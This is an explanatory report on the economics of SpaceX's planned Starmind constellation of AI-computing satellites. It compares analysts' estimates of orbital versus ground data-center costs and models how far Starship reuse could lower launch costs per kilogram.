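# Launch costs and the economic case for SpaceX's Starmind orbital data centers

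## What is Starmind, and what does SpaceX say it will do?

Starmind is a constellation of up to one million satellites planned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. The satellites would run artificial intelligence (AI) computing in orbit on solar power and send the results to Earth. SpaceX has had its own AI business since it bought Musk's company xAI in February 2026 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, approved the constellation in November 2026. SpaceX has not launched any of the satellites yet.

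An ordinary data center is a building full of computer chips. It draws electricity from the grid or its own power plant and uses part of it to cool the chips. An orbital data center does the same work on one or more satellites. Solar panels power the chips, radiators shed the heat, and a communication link sends the results to the ground. The satellites have no electricity bill, but they have to be launched on a rocket, so the economics of Starmind depend heavily on how cheaply SpaceX can launch. The company is counting on Starship, a very large rocket still in development, which it designed so that both stages return and fly again.

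SpaceX already runs the world's largest satellite network, Starlink, which provides internet access and had roughly 10,200 satellites at the end of June, according to the company's second-quarter webcast (SpaceX, 2026). Starlink satellites essentially relay data between places on the ground, where the real computing happens. Starmind satellites would carry AI chips and do the computing in orbit. According to Notebookcheck, Musk has described "racks of compute" that connect by laser with each other and with Starlink satellites, with the data then going to the ground by antenna or laser. Starmind would therefore use Starlink to return data to the ground. Radio plays only a supporting role, and *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) explains that the FCC's approval covers radio frequencies for backup communication and emergency command of the satellites.

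### The AI1 satellite

The first model is called AI1. SpaceX's *Starmind* website lists a wingspan of 70 m and a height of 20 m when unfolded, and a computing payload of 150 kilowatts (kW) at peak and 120 kW on average. The wingspan is mostly solar panel, and the satellite is wider than a Boeing 747-8 (TechSpot, 2026). Quartz (2026) puts the panels' total output at 150 kW, or 250 watts per square meter, so they cover about 600 square meters.

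Each AI1 satellite carries a modest amount of computing for its size. Musk compared the payload to a single Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of AI chips that draws around 140 kW on the ground, so Tom's Hardware describes one AI1 as about one rack in orbit. It would take thousands of these satellites to match a large data center.

SpaceX also gives a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kW per ton. This figure matters more to the project's cost than the wingspan does, because it shows how much weight a rocket has to lift for a given amount of computing power. AI1 weighs about 2.1 tons if SpaceX calculated the figure from peak payload power, or about 1.7 tons if it used the average.

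These are the figures from June 2026, and the design has since grown. On July 16 Musk raised the power to about 250 kW at peak and 160 kW on average. The revised average is less firm than the peak: Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, an October report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives it as a range of 160 to 210 kW, and adds that the satellite reaches its peak with help from batteries. Jin also reports a newer statement by Musk, that each AI1 will have solar panels of more than 250 kW, about 20% above what the International Space Station generates. The wingspan in the post he was answering had gone up too, to more than 75 m. (The same post put Starlink satellites at about 11 m for the V1.5 model, 30 m for the V2 Mini and 60 m for the next-generation V3.)

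| | June 2026 design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power | 150 kW | about 250 kW |
| Average power | 120 kW | about 160 kW (Jin: 160–210 kW) |
| Solar panels | 150 kW | more than 250 kW |
| Wingspan | 70 m | more than 75 m |
| Height | 20 m | no revised figure |
| Power per ton | 70 kW | no revised figure |

The revised power figures are the current ones, although SpaceX left the June figures on its website after Musk's announcement. Average power is the better guide to how much computing a satellite would deliver, because operators want expensive chips to run around the clock. A cautious reading puts that average at 160 kW. The larger version should weigh more because it has bigger panels and more heat to shed, but Jin's account of it gives no mass, so estimates of launch cost still have to rely on the smaller version's 70 kW per ton.

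The change of chips probably explains much of the growth. In June SpaceX presented AI1 as a platform for computing modules from any supplier. On August 4 Musk told analysts in the SpaceX webcast that the satellite would be "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer". The NVL72 is Nvidia's newer rack, with 72 Rubin graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, and Nvidia's Vera central processors. The broker XTB calls the arrangement a strategic partnership between SpaceX and Nvidia to develop the AI1 payload. Musk said SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia and would also use the satellite version of the rack on the ground, because he expected it to be simpler and cheaper than the standard one. SpaceX still plans to make its own AI chips at Terafab, a joint factory project with Tesla, presumably for later satellites.

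### From application to licence

SpaceX applied to the FCC in January 2026 for permission to operate up to one million of these satellites. Musk presented the AI1 design in a 30-minute video on June 8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026), days before SpaceX's initial public offering. On June 25, Wall's *Another 'Star' is born* (2026) reported that SpaceX would call the constellation Starmind. The project's website opened around July 9, according to a post of that date in Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026). Musk's larger power figures came a week later, and the Nvidia announcement followed in August.

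The FCC released its decision on November 25. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that the decision allows up to one million satellites in six orbital shells, or layers, between 500 and 1,002 km up. The FCC rejected objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and until November 2040 to complete the constellation, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

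SpaceX intends to start much sooner than that, though accounts of when differ. The documents for its share sale gave the date "as early as 2028". Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Reportedly Targets 2027-End For Initial Orbital AI Computing Tests*, citing Reuters, reports that executives then moved up the target for first tests to late 2027. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) also puts the first satellite launch in late 2027. Jin wrote in October that prototypes would fly on Starship in early 2027 and series production would begin toward the end of that year.

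Jin's account is the newest of these, and it resolves most of the conflict by assigning the early date to prototypes and the late one to satellites in quantity. The late date fits SpaceX's published plan for its new Gigasat factory in Bastrop, Texas, to begin producing and deploying thousands of AI satellites "as soon as late 2027". The early date is less well supported, since Jin does not say where it comes from. On the record, Musk said only "next year" in August, and Griessel reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, also spoke of 2027 at a Goldman Sachs conference in September. Early 2027 is therefore best read as the current target for a first prototype.

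### The case SpaceX makes for orbit

SpaceX promises that Starmind will provide "low-cost, high-performance AI compute", and it calls satellites the fastest way to add computing because electrical power has become so hard to find on Earth. Either claim could be true without the other. A company that cannot get a grid connection for years might pay extra for computing it can have sooner.

SpaceX's argument starts with sunlight. A solar farm on the ground produces nothing at night and loses output to clouds and the atmosphere. A satellite avoids those losses, but in most low orbits it still passes through the Earth's shadow many times a day. At 600 km, roughly the altitude SpaceX gave for AI1 in June, a satellite circles the Earth in about 97 minutes and can spend more than a third of each orbit in shadow.

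A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit seldom enters the Earth's shadow, because the orbit passes close to both poles and follows the line between the day and night sides of the Earth. That line shifts as the Earth travels around the Sun, so the plane of the orbit has to turn with it. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane. With the right tilt, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, which is the rate needed to follow the line through the year. Engineers call any orbit that does this sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is the one that gets the most sunlight.

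SpaceX says that AI1 will fly in a sun-synchronous orbit and "capture continuous solar power", which suggests a dawn-dusk orbit. At 600 km, sunlight would be nearly continuous, reaching the panels more than 95% of the time over a full year. For about three months around one of the solstices, the Earth's tilt would cause the satellite to pass through the Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit.

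Another part of the case is that the satellite needs no grid connection and takes up no land. Notebookcheck adds that it needs no zoning permits, at a time when data centers on the ground face opposition from neighbors and limits on water. SpaceX also estimates that cooling will take roughly a tenth of the power it does on the ground, because the satellite's radiators give off heat as infrared light, without chillers, cooling towers or fans.

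Musk says putting AI in space makes "extremely compelling sense" once the cost of reaching orbit "drops to a low number", which he did not specify. SpaceX likewise lists getting mass to orbit, which it plans to solve with Starship, among the three constraints it has to solve before it can build on a large scale. The other two are power and the supply of chips. In its share-sale documents, SpaceX nonetheless called itself "the only company with a commercially viable path" to orbital AI computing at scale.

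### The units

Arguments about whether Starmind can pay come down to a few quantities.

Dollars per kilogram measures how expensive it is to put mass into orbit. A hypothetical $100 million flight carrying 100 metric tons would work out to $1,000 per kilogram. The figure can be based on launch cost, which is what SpaceX spends on the flight, or launch price, which is what a customer pays, including SpaceX's margin. Launch cost is the relevant one for Starmind because SpaceX would be launching its own satellites.

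Mass per kilowatt is the satellite mass, in kilograms, that must be launched for each kilowatt that reaches the chips. SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton works out to about 14 kg per kilowatt (1,000 kg ÷ 70 kW). If the 70 kW refers to peak power, the same satellite has a mass of about 18 kg per kilowatt of average power. Lower is better because every kilogram costs money to launch.

People usually measure the size of a data center, on the ground or in orbit, by the electrical power its chips can draw. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. One gigawatt would take 6,250 AI1 satellites at an average of 160 kW each. SpaceX had 1.4 GW of computing on the ground at the end of June 2026 and expected to pass 2 GW by the end of the year. Its stated goal for orbit is 100 GW a year. Power is only a rough measure of useful work, because newer chips do more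 with each watt.

The levelized cost of energy compares power sources whose costs fall at different times. A gas plant is fairly cheap to build but burns fuel for decades, while nearly all the cost of solar panels comes at the start. Analysts add up everything a source costs over its life and divide by all the energy it produces, which gives dollars per megawatt-hour (one megawatt for one hour). Full versions of the calculation also discount later years, because money now is worth more than money later. For example, a satellite that supplied 160 kW continuously for five years would produce about 7,000 megawatt-hours. If we assume, purely for illustration, that its panels and batteries and their share of the launch cost $700,000, the energy would cost $100 per megawatt-hour. This excludes the chips, which are a separate expense wherever they run.

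## What did the July 2026 cost analysis argue?

The debate over Starmind's cost took its present form on July 15, 2026, when the technology news site Ars Technica published *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?*, five weeks after SpaceX had shown the AI1 design. The next day, Ars Technica's space editor, Eric Berger, used X to share a cost analysis of the million-satellite plan. This was most likely the same article, since both cover that plan and appeared a day apart.

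According to Basenor's summary, Berger concluded that the whole business case depends on exceptional performance by Starship, and that without it the economics don't work at the scale SpaceX proposes. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and runs a news blog, so this is a secondhand account from a minor outlet. But it fits other views from that month. On July 10, Sriram reported for Reuters in *SpaceX's near-term AI payoff seen tethered to Earth, not outer space* that analysts broadly said orbital AI depended on rapid reuse of Starship, lower launch costs and better satellite engineering. Bank of America's analysts called orbital AI's long-term viability "unproven".

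### The argument, step by step

Berger's conclusion depends on premises about the constellation's size, the cost of the satellites and the cost of launching them. The dollar figures below come from research by Deutsche Bank analyst Edison Yu and colleagues, dated July 14, as reported by 龙 in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The totals for the constellation are simple multiplication.

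1. SpaceX wants one million satellites that supply about 120 GW. These are SpaceX's figures, and 120 GW is a million times AI1's original average of 120 kW. Ars Technica puts the number of graphics processors at tens of millions, and potentially 100 million. (With 72 in each satellite, it would be 72 million.)
2. The satellites and their chips are expensive. Here the figures are outside estimates. Deutsche Bank expects AI1 to cost about $13,000 per kilowatt in 2029 without its chips, or $1.6 trillion for 120 GW. Chips at $21 billion per gigawatt would add $2.5 trillion.
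3. SpaceX has to launch all of it. The mass follows from SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton: a million satellites of about 2.1 tons each weigh 2.1 million tons. The cost per kilogram is again an estimate. At the $4,933 that Deutsche Bank assumes for early Starship flights, which don't reuse the upper stage, the launches alone would cost more than $10 trillion. At $398 they would cost about $850 billion.
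4. Therefore the plan pays only if launch becomes very cheap. This is Berger's conclusion.

The argument needs a comparison with ground data centers as well as the total bill, because 120 GW of computing is enormously expensive anywhere. On Deutsche Bank's figures for 2029, the same capacity on the ground would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, including chips. Launch cost is so important in this comparison because ground data centers don't have it.

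Comparing costs per kilowatt also requires assuming that a kilowatt in orbit does as much useful work as a kilowatt on the ground. That may not hold for jobs that spread across many chips, because satellites have to pass data to their neighbors by laser, while racks in a building share a dense switched network. Van Berkel (2026) considers this question alongside cost in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, published the same day as the Ars Technica article.

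### The trillion-dollar estimate from March

Ars Technica had covered the economics before, in a three-part series in March 2026. Futurism's *Elon Musk’s Orbital Data Centers Are Staggeringly Huge* cites the series' best-known estimate, that the bare-bones cost of deploying a million satellites would be more than a trillion dollars. Futurism noted that SpaceX's estimated valuation before its share sale was only slightly higher, and treated this as a sign of trouble.

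That comparison is weak because a company's valuation reflects the profits investors expect, while the trillion dollars would be spent over many years, and earlier satellites could help fund some of that spending.

A trillion dollars is also a low figure. It works out to $1 million per satellite, or about $8,300 per kilowatt for an AI1 averaging 120 kW. Deutsche Bank's figure of $13,000 per kilowatt is well above that even though it excludes chips and launch, so the March estimate is best read as a minimum.

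The series also included some support for the idea. Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026) quotes the first part, in which the engineer Andrew McCalip told Berger that orbital computing is "not physically impossible" and that the economic case is "really close". He thought the economics looked better for a company that, like SpaceX, owns both the rockets and the AI business.

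The main change between March and July was in the information available about the satellite. In March, nobody outside SpaceX knew how much power one satellite would supply or how much it would weigh, so they couldn't infer much about the cost of computing from the cost per satellite. With the June figures for AI1, anyone could convert a launch cost into dollars per kilowatt and compare it with the cost of a data center on the ground.

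### Deutsche Bank's path to parity

Deutsche Bank did this comparison for 1 GW and was more optimistic than Berger. iTiger's *By 2030, Space Data Center Costs to Match Ground-Based Levels* reports that in January the bank estimated an orbital data center would cost at least seven times as much as one on the ground. According to 龙, the July figures, which exclude the chips, start at about six times and fall quickly.

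| | Launch cost per kg | Power per ton | Orbit, per GW | Ground, per GW | Orbit ÷ ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, general-purpose satellites | $1,429 | not given | $115 billion | $20 billion | about 6 |
| 2029, AI1 | $398 | 70 kW | $27 billion | $23 billion | 1.2 |
| 2032, AI2 | $170 | 85–90 kW | $15 billion | $25 billion | 0.6 |
| Later, AI3 | $43 | 100 kW | $9 billion | not given | under a third |

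On this path the two costs cross between 2029 and 2032. The last launch cost is uncertain even within the bank's reported figures, which also include a final target of $32. Morgan Stanley's estimate gives a similar date. IT之家's *摩根士丹利预估2031年SpaceX轨道AI算力每年每瓦6.5美元* (2026) reports the estimate as $6.50 per watt per year in orbit by 2031, compared with $6.80 on the ground.

Leaving out the chips exaggerates the cost gap between orbit and the ground, whichever is cheaper. If we add the same $21 billion of chips to each side, orbit costs about 3.3 times as much as the ground in 2027, 1.1 times in 2029 and 0.8 times in 2032. Whether an estimate includes chips probably explains part of the disagreement between published multiples. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, for instance, estimated that orbit costs three times as much, according to an article quoted in the forum thread *Data Centers In Space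 Space space*.

### Is cheap launch enough?

According to Basenor's summary, Berger claims that cheap launch is necessary for orbital data centers. Musk makes the stronger claim that orbital AI makes compelling sense once launch costs fall, which treats cheap launch as more or less sufficient. Deutsche Bank's figures support Berger's claim much better than Musk's.

AI1 needs about 14 kg per kilowatt, so at $398 per kilogram, launching 1 GW would cost roughly $6 billion of the $27 billion total. If SpaceX were still discarding the upper stage in 2029, at the bank's $4,933 per kilogram, launch would cost about $70 billion and the total would be around four times the cost on the ground. That price is probably too pessimistic for a rocket that has been flying for years, since it describes early flights. But the scenario is plausible. Сизов (2026) reports in *Альтман і Маск полаялися в соцмережах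 через космічні ЦОДи* that SpaceX itself acknowledged, around its share sale, that Starship might not be fully reusable soon and that it might have to discard the upper stage on every flight.

The argument that cheaper launches would be sufficient is weaker. The general-purpose satellites in the 2027 case cost about $50,000 per kilowatt without chips, or $50 billion for 1 GW. Even if SpaceX launched them for free, they would cost two and a half times as much as the ground equivalent. The satellites also have to become much cheaper, and Deutsche Bank assumes that their cost falls by almost three quarters in two years.

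The satellites also have to become lighter. Subtracting the $50 billion of hardware from the 2027 total leaves $65 billion for launch, which implies a satellite mass of about 45 kg per kilowatt. Between 2027 and 2029 the launch bill falls to about a tenth of that, and lighter satellites account for nearly as much of the drop as cheaper flights do. This first fall in launch cost matters a great deal, but by 2029 launch is only about a fifth of the cost in orbit, so the satellite matters more after that. Cutting the launch price from $398 to $170 per kilogram with the same satellite would save a little over $3 billion per gigawatt, just about enough to reach parity.

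### Replies from SpaceX and Musk

SpaceX had not publicly responded to the cost breakdown as of July 16, according to Basenor. Musk announced the more powerful version of AI1 that day, but nothing suggests he meant it as a response.

In a March presentation that IBM quotes, Musk said the cost of AI in space would fall below the cost on the ground "much sooner than people expect", perhaps in two or three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. Deutsche Bank, which is fairly optimistic about Starship, estimates that orbit will still be about 20% more expensive in 2029, excluding the cost of chips. Both consider parity possible but differ by a few years on when it will arrive.

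Others doubt the schedule much more. In the days before the Ars Technica article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused Musk of selling public investors on space data centers in the short term. Altman competes with Musk and was answering an accusation of fraud, so his view alone is weak evidence. But Sizov adds that people with a stake in orbital computing, including founders of other startups and Google's own research team, similarly say it won't matter much until rockets are far cheaper and someone can mass-produce powerful satellites at low cost. Anthony Milovantsev of the consultancy Altman Solon told Reuters that orbital data centers won't displace any on the ground for at least ten years.

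### The three quantities that decide it

Berger stressed the launch cost per kilogram, which depends on how often Starship flies and how much of it SpaceX can reuse. For AI1, every $100 per kilogram adds about $1.4 billion to the cost of 1 GW.

Launch cost also depends on how many kilograms the satellite needs for each kilowatt. SpaceX is aiming for 100 kW per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt, which would cut launch costs by 30% from AI1's level even if the rocket didn't improve. Deutsche Bank doesn't expect SpaceX to reach that target until AI3.

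The longer a satellite lasts, the more computing SpaceX gets for its money. 董 reports in *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍，十年内难撼传统玩家* that Barclays expects a useful life of about five years, because operators can barely repair or upgrade hardware in orbit. A satellite that lasted four years would cost 25% more per year of service than one that lasted five.

Lifetime also affects the cost of ground data centers, and could move the date of parity by years. Deutsche Bank's ground baseline, which draws on the research group Epoch AI, includes about $17 billion per gigawatt for construction and equipment other than chips, plus $4.5 billion to run the site for five years. A building can outlast several generations of chips, and if that $17 billion served for fifteen years, the five-year cost would fall from $21.5 billion to about $10 billion. The bank's 2032 satellites, at $15 billion, would then still cost more.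 But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a new 1 GW site could cost close to $100 billion, with only about half of that for computing. At that price, AI1 would already be cheaper in 2029.

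## What does it cost to put a kilogram in orbit, and how far could Starship lower it?

The July analyses relied on forecasts of launch costs. Today's costs are a useful check on those forecasts but are hard to establish. Published figures for Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, range from about $630 to $4,000 per kilogram. Most of the spread comes from confusing what SpaceX spends on a launch with what it charges customers, and from dividing by different payload masses.

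### What Falcon 9 costs, and what SpaceX charges

Falcon 9 is partly reusable. Its booster lands and flies again, while SpaceX discards the upper stage on every flight.

Customers pay about $70 million for a Falcon 9 launch, or about $4,000 per kilogram. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues (2026), at the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, get the per-kilogram figure by dividing the price by 17.5 metric tons, the most the rocket can carry when SpaceX recovers the booster. Orrerie's *The Cost-to-Orbit Collapse* gives a list price of $69.75 million and a maximum payload of about 22.8 tons, which works out to roughly $3,060 per kilogram, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* puts the price at $2,700 to $3,000. The $4,000 estimate is better because Falcon 9 can lift 22.8 tons only if SpaceX discards the booster, and the list price doesn't cover that kind of flight.

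The cost figure for Falcon Heavy, the larger rocket that SpaceX builds from three Falcon boosters, has a similar problem. According to Contrary Research, SpaceX's share-sale filing puts it at roughly $1,400 per kilogram. That is what you get by dividing a $90 million price, for a flight that recovers its boosters, by the 64 tons the rocket can lift when it recovers nothing.

SpaceX's own costs are less certain because the company doesn't publish them. New Space Economy points out that even the 2026 filing gives no simple internal cost per Falcon 9 launch. Live in the Future's *SpaceX Spent $15 Billion on Starship. Falcon 9 Cost $400 Million* reports industry estimates of $15 million to $28 million per flight, or about $860 to $1,600 per kilogram with a 17.5-ton payload.

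*Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO*, an anonymous set of notes, gives the lowest and most detailed estimate, putting the cost of one more Falcon 9 flight at $10.5 million to $11 million. About $7 million of that is the upper stage, $1 million is the booster's share and $250,000 is propellant, which leaves about $2.5 million for everything else. Dividing $11 million by 17.5 tons gives $629 per kilogram. Orrerie reports the same figure as Falcon 9's internal cost, so the two are probably the same estimate and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

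| Per kilogram | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| about $4,000 | Falcon 9 price, booster recovered | $69.75 million ÷ 17.5 tons |
| about $3,060 | Falcon 9 price, payload too high | $69.75 million ÷ 22.8 tons |
| about $1,500 | "Present-day" cost in some models | not given |
| $860–1,600 | Falcon 9 cost, industry estimates | $15–28 million ÷ 17.5 tons |
| about $630 | Falcon 9 cost, lowest estimate | $11 million ÷ 17.5 tons |

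The $1,500 per kilogram in the table is the starting point in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. That figure is much too low to be the price SpaceX charges customers for a Falcon 9 launch. It is plausible as SpaceX's own cost, though near the top of the range, since it would mean the company spends about $26 million per flight.

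How far Starship has to lower launch costs depends on the starting point. A cost of $100 per kilogram would be one-fortieth of what Falcon 9 customers pay and one-fifteenth of Forethought's figure, but about one-sixth of the lowest estimate of what SpaceX already spends. The last two comparisons are the relevant ones for Starmind because they start from launch cost rather than the price customers pay.

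The breakdown in the anonymous notes also helps explain why SpaceX wants a different rocket. A $7 million upper stage adds $400 per kilogram to the cost of a 17.5-ton flight, so Falcon 9 couldn't get below $400 a kilogram even if the booster, propellant and ground crew were free.

### The formula

The cost of launching a kilogram on a reusable rocket depends on how much its two stages cost to build, how many times each stage flies, how much SpaceX must spend on every flight, and how much the rocket carries.

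**Cost per kilogram = (booster build cost ÷ booster flights + ship build cost ÷ ship flights + operations per flight) ÷ payload**

The "ship" is Starship's upper stage. Operations include propellant, ground crews, and inspecting and repairing the two stages between flights.

Forethought calculated Starship's cost per kilogram using a build cost of $90 million. Its figures imply about $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the ship. A flight that discards both stages costs $95 million, including $5 million for operations, or $475 per kilogram with a 200-ton payload. Flying each booster ten times would cut its hardware cost per flight from $60 million to $6 million, and flying each ship ten times as well would cut the ship's from $30 million to $3 million.

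| | Flights per booster / ship | Build cost per flight | Operations | Payload | Cost per kg | Cost per kg at 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable | 1 / 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tons | $475 | $950 |
| Booster reuse | 10 / 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tons | $228 | $410 |
| Full reuse, early | 10 / 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tons | $93 | $140 |
| Full reuse, like Falcon | 25 / 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tons | $51 | $76 |
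| Full reuse, better than Falcon | 50 / 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 tons | $32 | $48 |
| Full reuse, bullish | 100 / 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tons | $19 | $29 |

The last column, which is not from Forethought, applies the same flight costs to a payload of 100 tons. According to the investor Tunguz, SpaceX's filing gives that payload for a fully reusable Starship.

Payload shrinks as reuse increases because a returning ship has to save fuel for landing and carry the hardware it needs to survive the trip. Even so, reuse pays for itself many times over, and most of the savings come from the first ten flights of each stage. Flying the booster ten times saves $54 million per flight, and flying the ship ten times saves another $27 million. Going from ten flights to a hundred on both stages saves only $11 million more, $3 million of which comes from assuming that operations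 get cheaper. If operations stayed at $5 million, the cost in the last row would be $39 per kilogram instead of $19.

Propellant and ground operations set a minimum cost of about $13 per kilogram with a 150-ton payload, however many times the rocket flies. A full load of propellant, about 4,500 tons of liquid oxygen and methane, costs roughly $900,000, and Forethought guesses $1.1 million for ground operations.

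Twenty-five flights per booster is ambitious but well within what SpaceX has done, while a hundred is about three times its record. Jones and colleagues report that one Falcon 9 booster landed for the 35th time in June 2026, and Forethought puts the typical number of reuses at around 15. Forethought labels the 25-flight row "like Falcon", but SpaceX has never reused a Falcon 9 upper stage, so the comparison supports 25 flights for the booster but not for the ship.

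SpaceX's own targets fall in the lower half of the table. In a July 29 post quoted in Basenor's *Starship Below $100/kg to Orbit*, Musk said the cost would fall "well below $100/kg" given "immediate and complete reusability" and propellant made on site. Reusability matters more, because propellant is only about $6 of the cost per kilogram. SpaceX is more cautious in its share-sale filing, which says Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less.

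The formula leaves out the cost of developing the rocket. SpaceX had already spent more than $15 billion on development by the spring, according to Reuters' *SpaceX spending on Starship tops $15bn in rush for airline-like rocketry* (2026). Spread over 1,000 flights, that would add $15 million to each, more than the entire cost Forethought gives for an early reusable flight. The decision whether to launch Starmind should exclude this money because it is already spent, but investors who want it back would have to count it.

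### Payload: 100 tons or 200?

Tim Farrar, a satellite analyst at TMF Associates, gave a much higher estimate in a May 2026 client note. According to Live in the Future, he estimated that an expendable Starship launch would cost about $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram, and wrote that this was "not much lower than Falcon 9".

Farrar's estimate of $1,000 per kilogram is about twice Forethought's $475, mainly because Farrar assumes a smaller payload. Farrar assumes a flight costs $100 million and carries 100 tons, while Forethought assumes $95 million and 200 tons. With a 100-ton payload, Forethought's estimate would be $950, so payload accounts for $475 of the $525 gap.

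Farrar's payload is probably too low for this case, because the 100 tons in SpaceX's filing is for a ship that returns, and one that doesn't return can carry more. Forethought's 200 tons is a design figure that no flight has come close to. The heaviest load so far was 26 Starlink V3 satellites, which Jones and colleagues put at up to 2,000 kg each, so Starship has carried at most about 52 tons of satellites. At that payload, a $95 million flight costs around $1,800 per kilogram, more than any of the estimates above of what Falcon 9 costs SpaceX. But these were test flights, which SpaceX had no need to fill.

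The cost per kilogram also depends on the orbit. The satellites went to an altitude of about 270 km, while the Starmind licence covers 500 to 1,002 km. Sun-synchronous orbits are also harder to reach, because they run slightly against the Earth's rotation and so the rocket gets no boost from it. Either the rocket carries less or the satellites use their own engines to climb, and both add to the cost of a useful kilogram. None of the figures in the table account for this.

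Deutsche Bank's July model assumed $4,933 per kilogram for early flights that discard the ship, which looks high. With Forethought's costs in the formula, a fully expendable Starship would be that expensive only if it carried just 19 tons. The bank must be assuming a much more expensive rocket or charging early flights for fixed costs that Forethought ignores. The bank's figure for 2029, $398 per kilogram, looks easy to reach. SpaceX could do it without reusing the ship if each booster flew ten times and each flight carried a little over 100 tons.

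### Operations: $5 million or $35 million?

The other big uncertainty is what SpaceX would spend on each flight after it has built the rocket. Forethought assumes $5 million at first. Jones and colleagues assume far more, setting the recurring cost at 35% of the rocket's initial value in one scenario and 20% in two others. This covers propellant, maintenance, ground support and loading the payload.

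Jones and colleagues charge each launch for whatever value the rocket has left, so the first flight costs up to $900 per kilogram and the last includes no construction cost. After ten reuses, launching on a $100 million Starship costs $233 per kilogram at the 35% rate and $133 at the 20% rate, and launching on a $50 million Starship costs $67. These figures look fairly close to Forethought's, but they leave out construction. Spreading construction evenly over about ten flights raises them to roughly $300, $200 and $100. Forethought gets $93 for the same number of flights, and operations account for nearly all of the difference except in the third scenario.

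Falcon 9 gives a rough idea of which is more realistic. In the anonymous breakdown, everything except the two stages costs about $3 million per flight, including propellant. Starship is about ten times heavier at liftoff. If operating costs grew in proportion, they would be around $30 million, close to the most pessimistic scenario. They should grow more slowly, since a launch doesn't need ten times as many people, and catching the booster at the launch tower avoids having to retrieve it at sea. Still, $5 million looks optimistic for a new rocket with 39 engines and a heat shield to check. A cost of $100 to $300 per kilogram is a more reasonable expectation for the first few years of full reuse, if SpaceX achieves it.

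Forethought estimates that orbital computing would break even at a launch cost of about $100 per kilogram, which is at the bottom of this range.

### What Starship has done so far

Starship flew 11 times before 2026, always on suborbital paths. In May 2026 SpaceX introduced the current version, V3. Over the next three flights, the rocket reached orbit and a ship returned to the launch tower for the first time.

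| Flight | Booster | Ship | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (July 24) | Exploded on hitting the Gulf of Mexico | Suborbital; splashed down intact | 20 Starlink V3, all burned up |
| 14 (September 28) | Splashed down as planned | First to reach orbit; splashed down | 26 Starlink V3 in orbit |
| 15 (November 13–14) | Missed its planned catch and came down in the Gulf | 14 orbits; caught by the tower | 26 Starlink V3 in orbit |

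On Flight 13, the booster couldn't light all its engines for the landing burn and hit the water too fast. The ship survived reentry, made a simulated landing in the Indian Ocean and stayed in one piece when it tipped over. The satellites burned up because the ship never reached orbital speed.

Flight 14 reached orbit despite two engine failures. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines shut down early, as did one of the ship's six. Flight controllers debated for a few minutes whether to continue, then went ahead with a 19-second burn that put the ship in orbit. As a precaution, they cut the mission from ten hours to a little over three. Both stages came down in the sea, as planned.

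Flight 15 was SpaceX's first attempt to catch a ship, and the first to bring both stages back to the tower, where a pair of mechanical arms catches them. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026) reports that the booster's return burn ended early because of low fuel mass, and its guidance system automatically diverted it offshore. SpaceX was still looking for the root cause. The ship stayed up for about 22.5 hours. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that it then relit one engine to leave orbit, flew back toward the Texas coast, and fired three engines to flip upright and slow down before the arms caught it.

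This was a major step because it showed that a ship could return from orbit intact to its launch site. SpaceX has not yet reflown a ship, however. It has caught three boosters, all of the older V1 model, and reflown two of them. Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) notes that SpaceX has yet to show rapid reflight with either stage.

Losing the booster is now a more expensive problem than losing the ship. In May, Forethought described catching boosters as "semi-routine", but SpaceX has not yet recovered a V3 booster. At Forethought's build costs, each flight therefore uses up $60 million of hardware, not counting the ship. If SpaceX reused every ship ten times and lost every booster, a flight would cost $68 million, or about $450 per kilogram at 150 tons. That is only slightly cheaper per kilogram than discarding both stages and carrying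 200 tons. SpaceX has a good record with boosters, and V1 shows that the catch works, so the problem is likely temporary, but the low costs in the table depend on reusing both stages.

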